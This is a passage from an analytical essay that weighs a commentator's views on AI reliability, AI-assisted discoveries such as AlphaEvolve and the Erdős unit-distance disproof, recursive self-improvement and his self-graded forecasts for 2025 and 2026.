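De Gregorio explained his doubts about AI at work most clearly in a March 2026 talk for the chief executive of a large Spanish hospitality company. He published the talk as TheWhiteBox's *From 0 to 100 in AI. CEO Edition*. As in his o3 article, he said that AI does best where developers can check the answers, adding that they also need a lot of data. Writing has plenty of data but no agreed standard of quality, so he expects models to write average prose unless a person is closely involved.

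He then distinguished iteration from repetition. He thought AI was already good at iterative work, where a person and an AI improve something together, such as code, a financial model or a set of slides. But he thought it was far too unreliable for repetitive work, where it does the same task again and again without supervision. He said companies advertise it for automation anyway because layoffs are easier to sell than collaboration.

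De Gregorio cited results from METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The best result at the time was about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only an hour and ten minutes at 80%. He then calculated that an agent with an 80% success rate has a 10.7% chance of completing ten tasks in a row and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of completing fifty. An agent that succeeds 99.99% of the time would have a 99.5% chance of completing all fifty.

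The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only when one failure ruins the whole job. An agent that processes fifty separate invoices with 80% reliability gets about forty right, and the employer then has to decide whether finding and fixing the other ten costs more than doing the job by hand. METR's figure also covers many different tasks that take people over an hour. An employer can't infer from it how often a model will fail at one short task it repeats all day, which could be almost never or almost always.

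De Gregorio's own use of AI only partly supports his distinction. In August he described in TheWhiteBox how an agent had spent six hours collecting his data from a website. He divided the job into eight stages and had the agent produce a spreadsheet at each one for him to check, so an early mistake wouldn't spoil the later stages. He called agents excellent coworkers but said he still couldn't rely on them to summarize his email every day. Yet in June he had said that the two small, cheap Google models he used to extract data from invoices "work just fine", so AI was evidently ready for some repetitive work.

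He also thinks companies can make a model more reliable by training it on their own data. In June he reported that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, had trained an openly available Nvidia model in 24 hours to match Claude Opus 4.6 on Harvey's work, and that the model cost a fiftieth as much to run. He sells similar advice, but if such results are common, a model that fails at a company's work today may only lack training for it.

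His phrase "the most meaningful, economically valuable tasks" is therefore too broad. He accepted in early May that coding agents were already in real use, and coding is valuable work. In August he cited a study by Ramp, a company that handles business spending, in which the median employee's AI cost $12 a month while the top 1% cost about $7,500. Some of that money was probably wasted, but employers would be unlikely to pay $90,000 a year for one person's AI if it couldn't do anything important. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that in early 2026, AI was not reliable enough to do most complicated jobs without someone checking the results.

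### Cost and the distance to AGI

High costs are evidence about whether AI is a good business and how soon companies will adopt it, but they don't show that AGI is far off. A system that could do any office job for $1,000 an hour would still be AGI, even if hardly anyone could afford it.

De Gregorio usually separates the question of what AI can do from the question of whether it makes financial sense. In TheWhiteBox's *Why History Won’t be Kind to AI* (June 2026), he pointed out that James Watt's steam engine, patented in 1769, worked but had still barely affected productivity by 1830, partly because it used too much fuel. He thinks AI will change the world too, and that the question is when. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman made a similar distinction between critics such as Marcus, who doubt the technology, and critics such as the writer Ed Zitron, who doubt the finances.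 De Gregorio doubts both, so a reader could easily mistake his evidence about money for evidence about what the models can do.

Cost could still delay AGI indirectly, since investors may stop funding the training of better models. His complaint about reliability is more directly relevant to AGI, because most office workers can handle a routine task every day without someone checking each result, and a system that can't lacks an ability AGI should have.

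## The progress he grants and how his forecasts have fared

In 2024, de Gregorio called the leading models "pretty dumb" but also expected AI to transform science. He wrote in TheWhiteBox's *Top 10 Predictions for 2025* (2024) that the "real disruption" would come from faster scientific discovery, not from ChatGPT. He thought AI would find new laws by sifting through far more data than any person could, a process he called inductive discovery. This is compatible with his low opinion of the models because a system can find patterns in data without being intelligent in his sense.

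He granted progress in coding on similar terms. In June 2025 TheWhiteBox covered Codex, an OpenAI coding agent whose code changes developers were accepting in huge numbers. Because someone had approved each change, he took this as a sign that Codex could solve problems, not just spot them. That is better evidence than most benchmark scores, although a count of changes doesn't show how hard each one was. In the same issue he wrote that people exaggerated even AI's usefulness.

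### The discoveries that changed his mind

By October 2025 he had gone further, writing in TheWhiteBox's *Are AIs Discovering New Science?* that the latest models "might be the beginning of the creation of real intelligence" and that he had had to correct one of his strongest beliefs.

Some of his examples were a few years old. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that about 380,000 would be stable. Laboratories have made hundreds of the crystals. MIT researchers trained a model on about 39,000 compounds to recognize which ones kill MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, then used it to screen 12 million more. Some of the compounds it selected killed MRSA in the lab and left human cells largely unharmed. The researchers also worked out which parts of each molecule the model had relied on, a clue to how the drugs work.

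De Gregorio asked whether this was genuine discovery or only pattern matching. The answer makes no difference to a patient with an infection, and it matters less to the argument about AGI than the fact that both systems are specialists. A model that can only predict which crystals are stable is no closer to matching people across most intellectual tasks.

He was less careful about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical challenges, asks whether these equations can produce a singularity, such as a fluid whose speed becomes infinite. Google DeepMind and university mathematicians had used AI to find new examples of singularities. De Gregorio introduced this as the first real progress on a Millennium problem in more than a century, which can't be right, since he mentions later in the article that someone has already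 solved one. He acknowledged that the examples weren't a proof, but they also came from simpler fluid equations, so they were weaker evidence about Navier–Stokes than he suggested.

The testimony of two mathematicians impressed de Gregorio most. Scott Aaronson was writing a paper about how far one can reduce the errors a quantum computer makes when it checks a proof. He was stuck on a technical step until GPT-5, after some back and forth, suggested the right function to analyze. Terence Tao had planned to have an AI write code to search for counterexamples, but found it more productive to reason through the problem in conversation with it.

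De Gregorio trusted these reports because neither man was selling AI, and both might have preferred to protect their field from it. That is a good reason to believe the models helped, but it doesn't support his next claim, that they were now "exploring" and finding things they couldn't have known. Aaronson thought the idea should have been obvious, and GPT-5's training data could have included a similar function. In 2024, de Gregorio thought models could memorize patterns of reasoning, so he would probably have raised this objection then.

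But he said that a person had always helped with the mathematics, and that an AI can't test the new materials it proposes. He mentioned Periodic Labs, a startup that had raised $300 million to build automated laboratories for such tests.

### AlphaEvolve and the unit distance problem

In mathematics and computing, a program can do some of the testing. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which de Gregorio called one of the highlights of 2025, depends on this. A user supplies a program to improve and a way to score it. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that the system puts earlier programs into a prompt, language models write new versions, and automatic evaluators run and score them. A database stores the results, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses among them for later prompts. The system can therefore work even if the language models make many bad suggestions, as long as a few are good and the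 evaluators can identify them.

The result de Gregorio singled out was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that works for complex numbers and takes 48, which was new mathematics but saved only one multiplication.

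The system also matched the best known solution for about 75% of a set of open mathematical problems and improved on it for 20%, according to *Agentic System for Harder Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. ZIB, a mathematics institute in Berlin, reported that within weeks a team using conventional optimization software had beaten several of the system's records, including one for packing circles. The existing records had evidently left room for improvement that could be found without a language model.

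In his January 2026 review of the year for TheWhiteBox, de Gregorio was sure that AI had helped to discover things, but he asked whether the discoveries were world-changing breakthroughs and answered "Not quite." He also repeated that AIs don't adapt to new information in real time. The review was more cautious than his October article.

A much bigger result came four months later. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The question is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points: a straight line gives 8 such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12. (A cleverer arrangement gives 18.)

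Erdős thought that, for large numbers of points, a type of grid was close to the best arrangement. The number of pairs on such a grid grows only slightly faster than *n*, so he conjectured that the maximum is *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Disproving this means showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs.

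The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone* reported that nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician whom OpenAI consulted, told Scientific American that it was "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". If he was right, AI produced no interesting mathematics on its own in 2025, and de Gregorio had judged that year roughly correctly.

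After this result, it was also no longer true that models took part in mathematical discovery "always with the help of a human, of course", as he had written in October. But he deserves credit for conceding, seven months before this proof and on much thinner evidence, that AI was making real discoveries.

### Recursive self-improvement

If AI can discover better algorithms, it can also discover better ways to build AI, and the improved AI can then help build still better AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. According to Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, most "self-improving" agents improve their own prompts, tools and notes, whereas in true recursive self-improvement, AI would improve the data, architecture and training methods behind a stronger successor. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had achieved this yet, but that it "could arrive before most institutions are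 prepared", according to Der Spiegel (2026).

AlphaEvolve is a small example of the loop. It runs on Google's Gemini models, and in 2025 it found a faster way to do some of the calculations used to train Gemini, which shortened training by 1%. Google DeepMind reported that it also recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling. By May 2026 it was helping to design Google's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). These gains are useful, but a loop needs much larger ones to take off, since even ten successive cuts of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%.

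No definition or forecast of recursive self-improvement by de Gregorio has turned up, but some of his remarks are relevant to it. In his January review for TheWhiteBox, he wrote that running experiments is one of an AI lab's largest costs. He also estimated how much data would be used to train a model with ten trillion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a budget of 10^28 operations would cover about 167 trillion tokens. He called this a very coarse estimate and expected the real dataset to be smaller.

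He was explaining why companies build such large data centers, but the same facts suggest a limit on self-improvement. An AI that thinks of a better training method still needs many chips to test it, so research wouldn't speed up as much as thinking does.

In February 2026 he nevertheless told readers that an acceleration was coming. Two weeks later, in TheWhiteBox's *Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16k tokens/second, & AI for the Dead* (2026), he gave as an example a new tool for building mobile apps. Its makers had filmed a team member using it to build a copy of Pokémon Go, but he warned that the tool wasn't guaranteed to produce complete apps in one attempt. A company's own demonstration is weak evidence, and it can't show that progress in general is speeding up.

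Better evidence came on 5 November 2026, when METR, whose task-length estimates de Gregorio had cited in March, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

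De Gregorio announced an acceleration in his February remark about the app tool, nine months before METR published its estimate of one, but he didn't say how large it was or what caused it. METR's estimate also suggests that the cost of experiments had not prevented a large speed-up. It doesn't yet show a self-reinforcing loop, because the speed-up would have to keep growing as the models improve, and a single doubling could be a one-time gain. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, which de Gregorio has long said are the kind AI does best.

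He still doubts some claims of progress. In May 2026 a startup announced a model that could take in 12 million tokens at once for a fifth of the usual cost. In TheWhiteBox's *AI Washing Crisis, Semis Ripping, Anthropic's Dreaming, & More* (2026), de Gregorio called this "very, very unlikely", mainly because a company that had raised only $29 million was claiming to have solved a problem that far richer companies had not. That is a sensible first guess, but it is based on the company's budget rather than its model. Two months later he was quicker to believe a Chinese lab. The day after the release of Kimi K3, he wrote in TheWhiteBox that it went "head-to-head" with leading American models.

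### His forecasts for 2025 and 2026

De Gregorio publishes predictions each year and then scores them himself, which few commentators do. He gave his ten predictions for 2025 a total of 6.5 points. The table covers those about what AI can do.

| Forecast for 2025 | His own mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A "truly remarkable" AI discovery, "even leading to new Nobel Prizes" | Half | Too vague to judge |
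| Labs release models like OpenAI's o3 | Not marked separately | Right |
| These models search explicitly through possible solutions | Half | Wrong |
| The industry focuses on intelligence per dollar | Full | Right |
| Developers combine video models with reasoning models | Full | Too vague to judge |
| Language models control the entire logic of applications | None | Wrong |

The discovery forecast is hard to judge because he didn't say what would count as remarkable, and a discovery from 2025 could still win a Nobel Prize decades later. His forecast of the method was more specific and mostly wrong. He expected AI to find new laws in enormous datasets, but AlphaEvolve wrote and tested programs, and GPT-5 helped Aaronson with a step in a proof.

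His half mark for search should have been zero by his original definition. In December 2024 he had explained in TheWhiteBox that the coming models would explore a tree of possible solutions, dropping bad branches and opening new ones. He excluded o1-pro, an OpenAI model that made several attempts and chose the best, because it was "not actually searching". A year later he found that most models still followed a single line of reasoning, though they had become better at correcting themselves. The most expensive ones ran several attempts in parallel and kept the most consistent answer, which is close to what he had ruled out. He was right that OpenAI would release o3 in 2025 and that it wouldn't be the version the company had shown, but he expected it near the end of the year and it came in April.

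He was right about cost too, but his example exaggerates the trend. He compared o3's preview, at $4,500 per ARC-AGI puzzle, with Gemini 3 Flash, which got a similar score for $0.17, and called this a 26,000-fold reduction. The $4,500 run used 172 times as much computation as a cheaper o3 run that scored about 12 points lower. If cost was proportional to computation, the cheaper run cost about $26 per puzzle, and the fall from there to Gemini's price was roughly 150-fold, which is still remarkable for about a year.

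He cited Waymo's driverless cars as proof that his prediction about video models had been right. One company's system doesn't establish an industry trend, and he didn't say how many systems would. He judged his prediction about applications run entirely by language models more strictly, admitting that it had been wrong. He still considers these applications inevitable but no longer gives a date, so nobody can check that prediction.

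He also graded himself leniently on a forecast outside the table. He had said he wouldn't be surprised by a $2,000-a-month ChatGPT subscription, then gave himself full marks because a different company, Factory AI, had introduced a plan at that price.

His publicly available forecasts for 2026, in the January issue of TheWhiteBox, concern governments and markets. He expected governments to intervene more in AI, and he expected Anthropic and the French company Mistral, but not OpenAI, to list on the stock market. Anthropic has since filed for a listing. He said his prediction about Mistral was "totally based on vibes and zero evidence".
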